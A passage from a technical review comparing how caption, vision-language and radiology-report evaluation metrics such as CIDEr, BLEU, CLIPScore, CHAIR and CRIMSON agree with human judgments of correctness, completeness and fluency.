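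The metrics fail more badly when human captions are compared with model captions. Raters gave the human captions an average overall score of 4.56, against 4.25 for the best model, VinVL-large. The human captions' lead was larger in completeness (4.35 against 3.97) than in correctness (4.82 against 4.54). CIDEr reversed the order, with 111.5 for the human captions and 141.8 for VinVL-large. On CIDEr, the human captions scored barely higher than the weakest model, Up-Down, which had a score of 110.7 and a human rating of 3.88. CLIPScore put the human captions slightly ahead of VinVL-large, at 0.791 against 0.784, and RefCLIPScore gave both 0.834.

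One photograph shows a burst fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. Human raters gave the machine caption "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" 5 for correctness but 3 for completeness, because it leaves out the rainbow. Its CIDEr score was 139.2. Another machine caption used "spraying" instead of "spewing" and got the same human ratings, but its CIDEr score was 205.2. A human caption that mentioned the rainbow got full marks on both criteria but a CIDEr score of only 120.5.

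The set-up favours the models in one way and the human captions in another. Unified-VLP and both VinVL models had been trained to maximise CIDEr, which raises their CIDEr scores beyond what their quality warrants. Up-Down was not trained this way, and it still nearly matched the human captions. Kasai and colleagues drew a new human caption for the 13 percent of images where the original would have scored below 4, so the human average represents careful writers better than it represents MSCOCO captions in general.

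### Four tasks in MMHE

Oi and colleagues took 100 images for each of the four tasks. They assigned each image three models from a pool of ten, which ranged from small open models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B to GPT-4o. This produced 300 texts per task. Three of their five expert annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 on all five criteria, giving 18,000 ratings in total. The annotators also chose the best of the three texts for each image. Oi and colleagues tried to collect more ratings through crowdsourcing, but found it hard to get workers to apply the scales accurately.

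The metrics they tested include two VLM judges that return one overall score. FLEUR prompts LLaVA-1.5-13B to rate a text, and GPT-FLEUR does the same with GPT-4o. For captions, the Kendall correlations with each criterion were:

| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.007 | −0.016 | 0.087 | −0.038 | 0.145 |
| CLIPScore | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
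| FLEUR | 0.339 | 0.350 | 0.259 | 0.245 | 0.140 |
| GPT-FLEUR | 0.475 | 0.477 | 0.253 | 0.291 | 0.134 |

GPT-FLEUR also agreed far better with the annotators' overall choices, with an accuracy of 76.0 percent against 42.7 percent for CIDEr.

#### How much of this is noise?

Even a metric that scored texts at random would rarely have a tau of exactly zero. For n independent texts without ties, the standard deviation of tau under pure chance is

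σ_τ = √( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

With 300 texts this is 0.039, so 95 percent of random correlations would fall between about −0.08 and 0.08. The real uncertainty is larger because each image contributes three texts, which are likely to be similar in difficulty and content. If the three texts carried only as much information as one, the range would widen to ±0.13. Tied ratings can also widen the range. If a criterion took only two values, the range for tau-b, which corrects for ties, would be about ±0.09 even with 300 independent texts.

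By this standard, many of the correlations for overlap metrics are too weak to distinguish from chance. Oi and colleagues tested BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr and METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems. Of these metrics' 20 correlations with the five criteria for captions, 14 lie within ±0.08, and only one, between CIDEr and conciseness, is above 0.13. For referring expressions, 18 of the 20 lie within ±0.08. Oi and colleagues mark the criterion each metric favours most and least on each task, but for overlap metrics on these two tasks the marks mostly reflect chance.

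Noise does not fully explain CIDEr's weak results. Its correlation with correctness was 0.27 in THumB and almost zero in MMHE. The two studies use different coefficients, but for normally distributed data a Pearson correlation of 0.27 corresponds to a tau of about 0.17, still clearly above the MMHE value.

The likely reason is that the models in MMHE vary more in phrasing than those in THumB. The THumB models learned to caption from MSCOCO and produce captions much like its human ones, so differences in overlap with the references often come from differences in content. In MMHE, a true caption may share few words with the references. Including human captions in THumB had a similar effect. When Kasai and colleagues did so, CIDEr's correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.21 for correctness and from 0.18 to 0.11 for completeness. The correlations for CLIPScore, which uses no references, stayed within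 0.01 of their earlier values.

#### The favoured criterion changes with the task

On visual question answering, CIDEr correlates negatively with human ratings on all five criteria: −0.278 for correctness, −0.390 for completeness, −0.195 for clarity, −0.260 for fluency and −0.038 for conciseness. All but the last are well outside the range expected by chance. If there were no ties, a tau of −0.39 would mean that CIDEr ranked about seven in ten pairs of answers in the opposite order to the human ratings of completeness.

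The reference answers probably cause this. The questions come from OK-VQA, where reference answers are usually a word or two, so a full sentence with a correct explanation shares little of its wording with them. On document understanding, where the references are full sentences, CIDEr's correlations are all positive, between 0.158 and 0.238. A developer who used CIDEr to choose a question-answering model could easily pick one that people rate as worse on nearly every criterion.

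The VLM judges' correlations with human ratings are all positive, but the criterion with the highest correlation also changes from task to task. FLEUR correlates best with completeness for referring expressions (0.308) and captions (0.350), conciseness for question answering (0.447), and clarity for documents (0.446). Some of the differences between criteria are too small to mean much. On question answering, FLEUR's five correlations all lie between 0.38 and 0.45, and a difference of up to about 0.11 could arise by chance if the ratings on the two criteria were unrelated. That limit is lower when the two ratings rise and fall together.

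GPT-FLEUR's correlations with human ratings differ more clearly between criteria. On question answering, it correlates much more strongly with correctness (0.547) than with clarity (0.180), and on documents, more strongly with correctness (0.590) than with conciseness (0.295). For referring expressions, it correlates more strongly with completeness (0.306) than with correctness (0.197).

Oi and colleagues consider the strong correlation with completeness reasonable for referring expressions, since a phrase has to distinguish its object from the others. But the judge may weight the criteria the same way for every task, since the correlations also depend on how much the texts for each task differ on each criterion.

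They also conclude that conventional metrics neglect completeness in question answering and may therefore misjudge insufficient answers. This conclusion fits CIDEr and BARTScore but not GPT-FLEUR. BARTScore, which uses a language model to compare a text with its references, has a correlation of −0.202 with completeness, while GPT-FLEUR has correlations of 0.420 with completeness and 0.230 with conciseness.

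#### Do metrics pass badly written captions?

For captions, Oi and colleagues think the low correlation with fluency suggests that metrics tend to give high scores even to texts that aren't fluent. The ratings support this only in part. Most fluency ratings are 5, and with so little variation, the correlation can be low even if a metric gives every badly written caption a lower score.

The ratings did vary enough for some metrics to correlate with them, however. On the same 300 captions, GPT-FLEUR's correlation with fluency was 0.291 and FLEUR's was 0.245, while those of CIDEr and CLIPScore stayed near zero. The two judges may respond more to bad prose itself, or they may detect it indirectly, if the models that write badly also make more factual errors. The correlations can't separate these explanations, and Oi and colleagues offer only one example of a judge missing bad prose. A scrap of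 program code, "UIView", interrupts a description of a street at night and the rest of the text repeats itself, but FLEUR largely missed the problem.

A metric whose scores had exactly zero correlation with fluency would be ignoring it, and would score a clumsy caption on its content alone. That is a real weakness, especially in a training reward, but it differs from the fault people usually suspect, which is favouring fluent wording over truth. On captions, CLIPScore and both judges have a higher correlation with correctness than with fluency. For CIDEr, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero.

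### Longer descriptions and newer ratings

Current models often describe an image in a paragraph, which leaves much more room for errors, omissions and repetition. Not all recent human ratings help to separate these faults. *DISCODE* (Inoue, Goto and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences between pairs of captions for 6,000 images, including paintings, sketches and infographics. Annotators considered relevance, descriptiveness, correctness and fluency but gave only one overall verdict. The researchers also replaced any image on which the annotators did not reach a consensus. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes many pairs in which one caption is more accurate and the other more complete. Those pairs would reveal the most about which criteria a metric favours.

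*VELA* (Matsuda, Wada et al., 2025) introduced LongCap-Arena, a collection of 7,805 machine-generated captions averaging about 100 words. At least three crowdworkers rated each caption on each of three criteria: descriptiveness, which corresponds to completeness; relevance, which corresponds to correctness; and fluency, which is broader than usual because it also penalises repetition and unnecessary phrases. The researchers used most of the captions to train their own metric, also called VELA, and compared metrics on two test sets of about 100 captions each. With so few captions, a tau within about 0.13 of zero could easily be due to chance.

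*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) presents DOCENT, a collection that includes 600 comparisons between machine descriptions of paintings, sketches and sculptures from the US National Gallery of Art. Art history students saw the artwork, an expert's description and two machine descriptions. They decided which machine description had fewer mistakes, which had fewer omissions and which was better overall, taking five minutes on average. Ananthram and colleagues deliberately left out fluency, following the advice of Kasai and colleagues.

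The students agreed only moderately with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.51 for mistakes and 0.41 for omissions. The comparisons also overlap because they all come from four descriptions of each of 100 works. Correlations within about 0.1 of zero are therefore doubtful.

For LongCap-Arena, the table gives tau-c on the two test sets, separated by a slash. For DOCENT, it gives Spearman correlations between differences in metric score and the students' judgments about mistakes and omissions, where a positive figure means agreement.

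| Metric | LongCap-Arena, correctness | LongCap-Arena, completeness | LongCap-Arena, fluency | DOCENT, correctness | DOCENT, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.024 / −0.101 | 0.286 / 0.320 | 0.255 / −0.035 | −0.070 | 0.118 |
| CIDEr | 0.067 / −0.034 | −0.070 / 0.040 | 0.044 / 0.019 | −0.118 | −0.009 |
| CLIPScore | 0.186 / 0.225 | 0.245 / 0.273 | 0.255 / 0.245 | 0.145 | 0.176 |
| FLEUR | 0.026 / 0.106 | 0.173 / 0.126 | 0.005 / −0.031 | −0.053 | 0.029 |
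| GPT-4o, asked about each criterion | 0.368 / 0.373 | 0.541 / 0.436 | 0.209 / 0.252 | 0.469 | 0.338 |

GPT-4o scored each criterion separately, so its row shows how well it judges each quality rather than which one it favours in an overall score. It judged completeness better in LongCap-Arena and correctness better in DOCENT. The newer GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on both criteria in DOCENT, with 0.584 for mistakes and 0.454 for omissions.

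Even a judge whose scores correlate reasonably well with human ratings can miss obvious inventions. In one example from Matsuda and colleagues, a caption described a bench and two parked cars that weren't in the picture. Crowdworkers rated its correctness 0.47 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o gave it 0.9.

Low correlations with fluency are partly due to disagreement among raters. Matsuda and colleagues asked six more people to rate the test captions and compared each person's ratings with the existing averages. Tau was 0.49 to 0.56 for completeness and 0.47 to 0.53 for correctness, but only about 0.24 for fluency. VELA reached 0.574 and 0.390 for fluency on the two test sets, so the averaged ratings follow some pattern. But VELA was trained on thousands of similar ratings, so it could learn what these raters considered fluent, and a new rater might not share their view.

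A metric that simply rewarded long texts would look good on CapArena, an earlier set of human preferences about descriptions of web images, but bad on DOCENT. On CapArena, Ananthram and colleagues found that length alone ranked models in much the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.71. In DOCENT, longer descriptions tended to have more mistakes (−0.270), and length had no relation to omissions (−0.002).

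### Which way each kind of metric leans

Overlap metrics correlate more strongly with correctness than with completeness in THumB, where the captions are short and similar in style to the references. This difference disappears on MMHE's captions. On longer texts, BLEU correlates more strongly with completeness, by 0.26 and 0.42 on the two LongCap-Arena test sets and by 0.19 in DOCENT. METEOR shows the same pattern in DOCENT, with correlations of −0.103 for mistakes and 0.260 for omissions. CIDEr doesn't consistently favour either criterion on long texts because it barely correlates with either.

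Developers therefore can't assume that the THumB result holds for current models, and for long descriptions, BLEU scores may reflect coverage but hardly reflect accuracy. Overlap metrics don't consistently favour fluency in any of these collections. The closest case is BLEU, whose correlation with fluency was 0.255 on one LongCap-Arena test set but −0.035 on the other.

CLIPScore tends to correlate slightly better with human ratings of completeness than with ratings of correctness. The gap is 0.09 in THumB, 0.01 on MMHE's captions, 0.06 and 0.05 in LongCap-Arena and 0.03 in DOCENT. Only the THumB gap is large enough to suggest much by itself, though all five are in the same direction. *SPECS* (2025) reports the opposite on two sets of short captions, where CLIP's Pearson correlations with correctness and thoroughness were 0.64 and 0.58 on MSCOCO images, and 0.53 and 0.50 on Flickr8k images.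 All four are much higher than in THumB, possibly because those sets contain more captions that don't fit the image at all. Such captions would get low ratings on both criteria, which would make the two hard to separate.

In THumB, where nearly all captions match their image at least roughly, CLIPScore's correlation with the completeness ratings was twice BLEU's. This also casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why BLEU-1 ranks acceptable captions better than CLIPScore. They suggest that image-text similarity identifies mismatched captions but hardly reflects how complete or well worded a matching caption is. They may still be right about wording, which hardly varied in THumB.

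CLIPScore's results also give the strongest support in these ratings for the suspicion that metrics favour fluency. In LongCap-Arena it correlates with fluency (0.255 and 0.245) at least as well as with correctness (0.186 and 0.225), although the differences are well within the noise. The broad definition of fluency may explain this, since a repetitive caption loses fluency points and usually covers less of the image too. CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens (word pieces), so the standard CLIPScore doesn't assess most of a long caption. When Matsuda and colleagues scored each sentence separately and averaged the results, the correlation with completeness fell to −0.086 and 0.128, probably because an average does not reward a caption for adding another true sentence. On MMHE's short captions, where annotators rated fluency and conciseness separately, CLIPScore's correlation with fluency was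 only 0.032.

On MMHE's captions, the scores of VLM judges that give one overall score correlate about equally with human ratings of correctness and completeness, and less with fluency. GPT-FLEUR's correlation with correctness is 0.18 higher than its correlation with fluency, a larger gap than chance would easily produce. On long captions, the judges' scores track completeness more closely than correctness. In LongCap-Arena, G-VEval, which prompts GPT-4o to reason about a caption before scoring it, has correlations of 0.283 and 0.381 with completeness and 0.225 and 0.222 with correctness. LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained to judge other models' answers, reached 0.509 for omissions and 0.412 for mistakes in DOCENT.

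A bias of this size can affect what a model learns. Ananthram and colleagues' metric, PoSh, uses a language model to check which objects, attributes and relations in a description also appear in the reference, and which of those in the reference are missing from the description. It correlates at 0.519 with the judgments about mistakes and 0.581 with those about omissions, so it tracks both well and omissions slightly better. The researchers trained one copy of a vision-language model to maximise PoSh and another to imitate the expert descriptions. Seven graduate students then compared the two models' descriptions of 40 artworks on a scale from −2 to 2. The PoSh-trained model did better on omissions (+0.43) and worse on mistakes (−0.24), and the students slightly preferred it overall (+0.14). The students agreed poorly about mistakes (alpha 0.24) and overall quality (alpha 0.18), so the size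 of the trade-off is uncertain.

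## Metrics that compare a text with reference texts

Overlap metrics correlated weakly and inconsistently with human ratings in THumB and MMHE, largely because they compare a text only with its references. A false word therefore lowers the score only by breaking matches with those references. Counts of invented objects in captions and radiologists' counts of errors in chest X-ray reports show how much this matters in practice.

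### How the scores are calculated

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision p_n, the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so a caption can't gain by repeating "dog". BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

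BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the text is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter text it is exp(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the text and r the length of the reference. Without this penalty, a text of only a few words likely to match the reference could get a perfect score. If the text shares no four-word sequence with any reference, as often happens with single sentences, p₄ is zero and so is BLEU.

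CIDEr also uses n-grams of one to four words, but gives more weight to the rarer ones. The weight of n-gram k in a text is

g_k = tf_k × log(N / N_k)

Here tf_k is the share of the text's n-grams that are k, N is the number of images in the collection, and N_k is the number of images whose references contain k. An n-gram that appears in the references of every image gets a weight of zero. The weights form one vector for the text, g(c), and one for each of its m references, g(s_j). For each n, CIDEr averages the cosine similarity between the text and its references:

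CIDEr_n = (1/m) Σ_j g(c)·g(s_j) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(s_j)‖)

The final score is the mean over the four values of n. Most papers use a variant, CIDEr-D, which limits the credit for repeated words, penalises differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. They usually report the score as a percentage, so scores above 100 are common.

SPICE parses the caption and the references into simple facts about objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as (dog), (dog, black) and (man, next to, dog). The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the caption's facts that appear in the references and the share of the references' facts that appear in the caption. Synonyms count as matches, and grammar affects the score only if it causes a parsing error.

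BERTScore compares words by meaning. A language model converts each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For a text c and a reference s, precision is

P = (1/|c|) Σ_{x in c} max_{y in s} cos(x, y)

Recall R is computed the same way but starts from the reference's words, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). A review of medical systems, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which can get a high BERTScore although they share almost no words. The review also warns that the metric may reward plausible but false statements. Both effects occur because words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, even opposites such as "left" and "right".

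### One wrong word and one true detail

In this example, a photograph shows a man on a beach beside a black dog, and the only reference is "a man is standing on a beach next to a dog". The CIDEr column uses the original formula with invented rarity weights. Words such as "a" and "on" have a weight of 0, "man", "standing" and "next" have 2, and all other words have 4. Sequences of two or more words all have the same weight.

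| Caption | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| a man is standing on a beach next to a cat | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| a man is standing on a beach next to a black dog | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| a man is standing on a beach next to a | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| a man is standing on a beach | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| there is a dog beside the guy on the beach | 0.00 | 0.18 |

BLEU penalizes a change according to how many n-grams it breaks, regardless of how serious the error is. Replacing "dog" with "cat" affects only the last n-gram of each length, so the precisions are 10/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, and their geometric mean is 0.89. Adding the true word "black" breaks more n-grams, so the accurate and more informative caption scores lower than the one with the wrong animal. Putting the man on a street instead of a beach would lower BLEU to 0.70, because a word in the middle belongs to more n-grams than a word at the end.

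CIDEr gives almost the same score to the caption with the wrong animal and the caption with the extra detail. SPICE distinguishes them better. The reference contains five facts: the man, the beach, the dog and two relations. The cat caption matches three of them and scores 0.60, while the black-dog caption matches all five, adds one and scores 0.91. The added detail still lowers the score, even though it is true.

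The other captions show that these metrics don't measure fluency either. The unfinished sentence has the highest BLEU and CIDEr scores in the table, and the fluent, accurate paraphrase has the lowest. BLEU and CIDEr measure how closely a text's wording resembles that of the references. This resemblance correlates with fluency when badly written texts also use unusual wording, and with factual grounding when false texts do. Captioning benchmarks usually have about five references per image, which gives a paraphrase more chances to match, so real scores are less extreme than these.

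The caption that omits the dog scores well below the one that calls it a cat. A model that can't reliably identify the animal will therefore score higher by guessing than by omitting it, so using the metric as a training reward could encourage guessing.

### Counting invented objects

In 2018, captioning models were improving quickly on these metrics, but few researchers had checked how often the captions mentioned things that weren't there. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to find out. It has two versions:

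CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR checks captions for 80 kinds of object that annotators had outlined in the MSCOCO photographs. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to one of these kinds. An object counts as present if the annotators outlined it or a reference caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people rarely mention everything in a picture, and the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables.

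For one photograph, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so the caption's CHAIRi is 0.33. Its CIDEr score was 0.87, while another model's accurate caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored only 0.54.

The study compared seven captioning designs, all using recurrent networks to produce text. FC and LRCN used a single summary of the image, while Att2In and TopDown could attend to different parts of it. TopDown-BB attended to regions proposed by an object detector, and Neural Baby Talk built its sentences around detected objects. The seventh was trained adversarially, with a second network trained to distinguish its captions from human ones. Between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of the captions contained a hallucinated object.

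The objects that models invented were usually plausible, such as a table after "sitting at" or a surfboard on a beach. Models that hallucinated more tended to make the errors a language model would make without seeing the image. Plausible words are also the most likely to appear in a reference, so a metric based on references is poorly suited to discouraging them.

For three of the models, Rohrbach and colleagues correlated each caption's score with the absence of hallucination. The correlations were 0.19 to 0.26 for CIDEr, 0.17 to 0.24 for METEOR and 0.22 to 0.32 for SPICE. SPICE had the highest correlation for every model, as expected, because it checks objects separately. All three metrics penalise hallucination somewhat, but a caption can still score well despite an invented object if enough of its other words match.

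They also tested whether CHAIR captures something people care about. For each of 500 images, three crowdworkers rated captions from five models on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers correlated the five captions' ratings with their metric scores for each image, then averaged the correlations over all images. They repeated this after adding 1 − CHAIR to each score.

| Score | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
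|---|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 0.269 | 0.282 | 0.248 |
| Metric plus 1 − CHAIRs | 0.299 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Metric plus 1 − CHAIRi | 0.304 | 0.322 | 0.281 |

The gains are modest but similar for all three metrics, so the workers' preferences reflected errors that the scores had missed. The sum is a rough combination in which each number's weight depends on its scale, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight hallucination should have. SPICE, which detected hallucination best, had the lowest correlation with preferences, perhaps because people also noticed qualities that it doesn't measure.

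CHAIR checks only the objects on its list, so it misses an invented kangaroo. It can also count an object that is in the picture as hallucinated if neither the outlines nor the references include it. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) distinguishes object hallucination from errors in attributes and relations, and CHAIR detects only the first. A caption that calls a red car blue gets a perfect score, and so does one that says a man is standing behind a horse he is riding.

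CHAIR doesn't count omissions either, so a low rate may mean that a model is cautious rather than accurate. The rate also depends on how a model generates text. Fieback and colleagues found that InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, hallucinated 10.4 percent of the objects it mentioned when it chose words partly at random, and 7.6 percent when it searched for the most probable sentence. With the second method it also mentioned slightly fewer objects, 5.1 per image instead of 5.6.

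### What happens when models train on CIDEr

Captioning models of this period were usually trained in two stages, first to predict the next word of human captions and then to write whole captions with CIDEr as the reward. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five model designs before and after the second stage. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with larger models trained on millions of image-text pairs. They also tested two of these models on NoCaps, a collection that includes many objects missing from MSCOCO, and extended CHAIR's list to 139 kinds of object for this test.

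| Model and images | CIDEr, before → after | Captions with a hallucinated object (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN, MSCOCO | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 |
| FC, MSCOCO | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 |
| Att2In, MSCOCO | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 |
| TopDown, MSCOCO | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB, MSCOCO | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 |
| OSCAR Base, MSCOCO | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0 → 13.5 |
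| VinVL Base, MSCOCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0 → 10.9 |
| VinVL Large, MSCOCO | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5 → 10.6 |
| OFA Large, MSCOCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| VinVL Base, NoCaps (unfamiliar objects) | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2 → 32.1 |
| OFA Large, NoCaps (unfamiliar objects) | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2 → 12.4 |

CIDEr rose in every row, while hallucination rose in some, fell in others and often hardly changed. The MSCOCO test set has 5,000 images, so a change of about one percentage point could be chance. Hallucination clearly increased for TopDown and TopDown-BB and probably for Att2In, but there is little evidence that it changed for the four larger models on familiar images. For VinVL Base on unfamiliar objects, the share of captions with a hallucination rose by half.

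Dai and colleagues suggest that CIDEr training encourages models to include more detail, which is often wrong when they don't recognise the objects. After this training, OFA Large described a dresser without a mirror as "A chest of drawers with a mirror on top of it". The reference mentioned "something on top", so the new caption resembled it more closely than the model's caption from before the training, which mentioned only the drawers.

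The settings for generating captions also affect the hallucination rate. When Att2In kept only one candidate sentence at a time instead of five, its rate after CIDEr training was 10.8 percent, the same as before the training. Adversarial training had the opposite effect to CIDEr training, lowering hallucination from 10.7 to 8.2 percent and CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3. Earlier human evaluations had found the two models' captions about equally good, but a developer who selected models by CIDEr would have rejected the one that hallucinated less.

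CIDEr training therefore does little to control whether captions are truthful, though it doesn't reliably make them less so. The risk of untruthful captions is greatest for images unlike those in the training data.

### Errors in radiology reports

Medical reports are a good test of reference-based metrics because factual errors in them can harm patients, and because specialists have counted these errors. For example, "there is a pneumothorax" and "there is no pneumothorax" are both fluent and share nearly all their words, but only the first describes a collapsed lung.

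#### The ReXVal ratings

For the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 50 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, a hospital collection. For each study and each of four metrics, they selected the report from elsewhere in the collection that scored highest against the radiologist's own report. None of the reports were written by AI. The metrics were BLEU, BERTScore and two that compare medical content: CheXbert similarity, which uses a model trained to recognise 14 conditions and other observations, and RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical terms in the reports and the relations between them.

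Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in the resulting 200 reports and marked each error as clinically significant or not. They used six categories: false findings, omitted findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons that the reference doesn't make, and omitted changes since an earlier scan. None of the categories concerns language, so fluency could not affect the counts.

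In the first analysis of these counts, Kendall's tau between higher metric scores and fewer significant errors was 0.50 for BERTScore, 0.46 for RadGraph F1, 0.45 for BLEU and 0.42 for CheXbert similarity. A later review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, names RadGraph F1 as the strongest single metric in the comparison, so it is uncertain whether RadGraph F1 or BERTScore ranks first. Harvard Medical School's summary of the published study, *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, concludes that the metrics did not reliably identify clinical errors.

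The correlations look high compared with those for captions, but much of the agreement may come from differences between patients. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) found that report length alone correlated with the number of errors (tau = 0.546). A complicated case needs a long report, which offers more chances for error and is harder to match word for word. A metric's scores can therefore correlate with error counts mostly because both depend on how difficult the case is.

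Schwartz and colleagues removed this effect by comparing only reports for the same X-ray. The table gives the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, in which a metric scored the report with fewer errors higher; chance is 50 percent. The last three metrics use language models to check individual statements. RadFact checks each sentence against the reference, GREEN lists and counts errors, and CRIMSON also weights errors by clinical importance (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, *CRIMSON*, 2026).

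| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 45.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| BERTScore | 56.0 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8 | 72.6 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L do no better than chance, but ROUGE-L does much better in comparisons across patients. Baharoon and colleagues correlated metrics with significant errors across the 50 patients, separately for each of the four sets of retrieved reports, and ROUGE-L reached a tau of 0.54 to 0.67. They counted all six kinds of error, while Schwartz and colleagues counted only false findings and omissions, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

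Metrics designed for medical content also favour one criterion over another. RadGraph F1 and RadFact detect false findings (poor correctness) but are not clearly better than chance at detecting omissions (poor completeness). CheXbert F1 shows the reverse pattern.

However, ReXVal is an unusually hard test for BLEU. One of the four reports for each X-ray was chosen because it had the highest BLEU score in a large collection, so BLEU will nearly always rank it first, whatever errors it contains. This largely settles three of the six possible comparisons between reports in advance. The same problem affects the other three metrics used to select reports. The reports chosen to maximise BLEU also had more significant false findings, 0.61 on average, compared with 0.36 for those chosen to maximise BERTScore and 0.30 for RadGraph F1.

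#### Reports written by AI

In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reports that no metric had selected. Radiologists counted errors in three AI-written reports for each of 208 studies. Within a study, the tau between high scores and few significant errors was 0.195 for GREEN, 0.160 for BERTScore and 0.153 for BLEU. BLEU's result is weak and uncertain (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.27) but better than chance, unlike in ReXVal. The way ReXVal selected its reports probably explains at least part of the difference. When Xu and colleagues pooled reports across studies, GREEN still had a tau of 0.183, but the taus for BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore could not be distinguished from zero.

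The radiologists also counted readability problems separately, so their ratings help test the suspicion that metrics favour fluency over truth. As that suspicion predicts, BERTScore had a tau of 0.251 with low numbers of significant readability errors and only 0.049 with low numbers of false findings. But the readability comparison included only 35 studies, and the two uncertainty ranges overlap (0.01 to 0.48 and −0.06 to 0.16), so the difference could be chance. No metric in the study clearly tracked false findings. Omissions were easier to track, with a tau of 0.503 for CheXbert and 0.250 for GREEN.

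Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists annotate 100 AI-written reports. For false findings, CRIMSON ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly by either radiologist's counts, while BLEU-4 ranked 47 percent correctly by one's and 63 percent by the other's. On omissions, BLEU-4 did as well as CRIMSON or slightly better. The reports in each pair came from different patients, so the difficulty of the case may again have helped BLEU-4. Agreement between the radiologists was limited. One radiologist's counts correctly predicted the other's ranking for 58 to 71 percent of pairs, depending on the type of error and whose counts were used to make the prediction.

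#### Metrics that count clinical errors

Metrics that list errors can make the weights of different criteria explicit. CRIMSON gives each abnormal finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is minor and 0 if it is expected, such as a hardened aorta in an old patient. For a report with more correct findings than errors, the score is

S = (C − F) / W

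C is the credit for correct findings, F is the total weight of invented findings, and W is the total weight of the findings in the reference. Suppose the reference contains an urgent pneumothorax with a weight of 1 and a less urgent build-up of fluid with a weight of 0.5, so W is 1.5. A report that misses only the fluid scores 1/1.5, or 0.67. A report that finds both but invents a nodule with a weight of 0.5 scores (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5, also 0.67. A report that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.33. Invented and missed findings of equal importance therefore lower the score by the same amount, and a hospital that wanted to treat them differently could change the formula.

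On the ReXVal counts, CRIMSON's tau was 0.61 to 0.71 across the four sets of reports, and GREEN's was 0.62 to 0.70, so the more detailed weights made little difference to how well the final score agreed with the counts. When Baharoon and colleagues used only CRIMSON's weighted count of errors, tau rose to between 0.77 and 0.80. CRIMSON also passed all 30 cases in a test they built with radiologists, while GREEN passed 10, BERTScore 6 and BLEU 4. The test covers features they designed CRIMSON to have, such as sensitivity to a patient's age, so it is weaker evidence than the independent error counts.

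Papers on other recent metrics of this kind also report better results than those of overlap metrics. *RadReason* (2025) gives a tau of 0.730 for its own metric on ReXVal, against 0.640 for GREEN. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) uses RadEvalX, a separate set of 100 report pairs. On this set, the Spearman correlation with significant errors is 0.096 for BLEU-4, 0.195 for BERTScore, 0.433 for GREEN and 0.548 for the paper's own metric. A simple count taken from the reference alone reached 0.201, slightly more than BERTScore. This is further evidence that part of any such correlation reflects the case rather than the quality of the evaluated report. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with the ReXVal counts isn't enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable.

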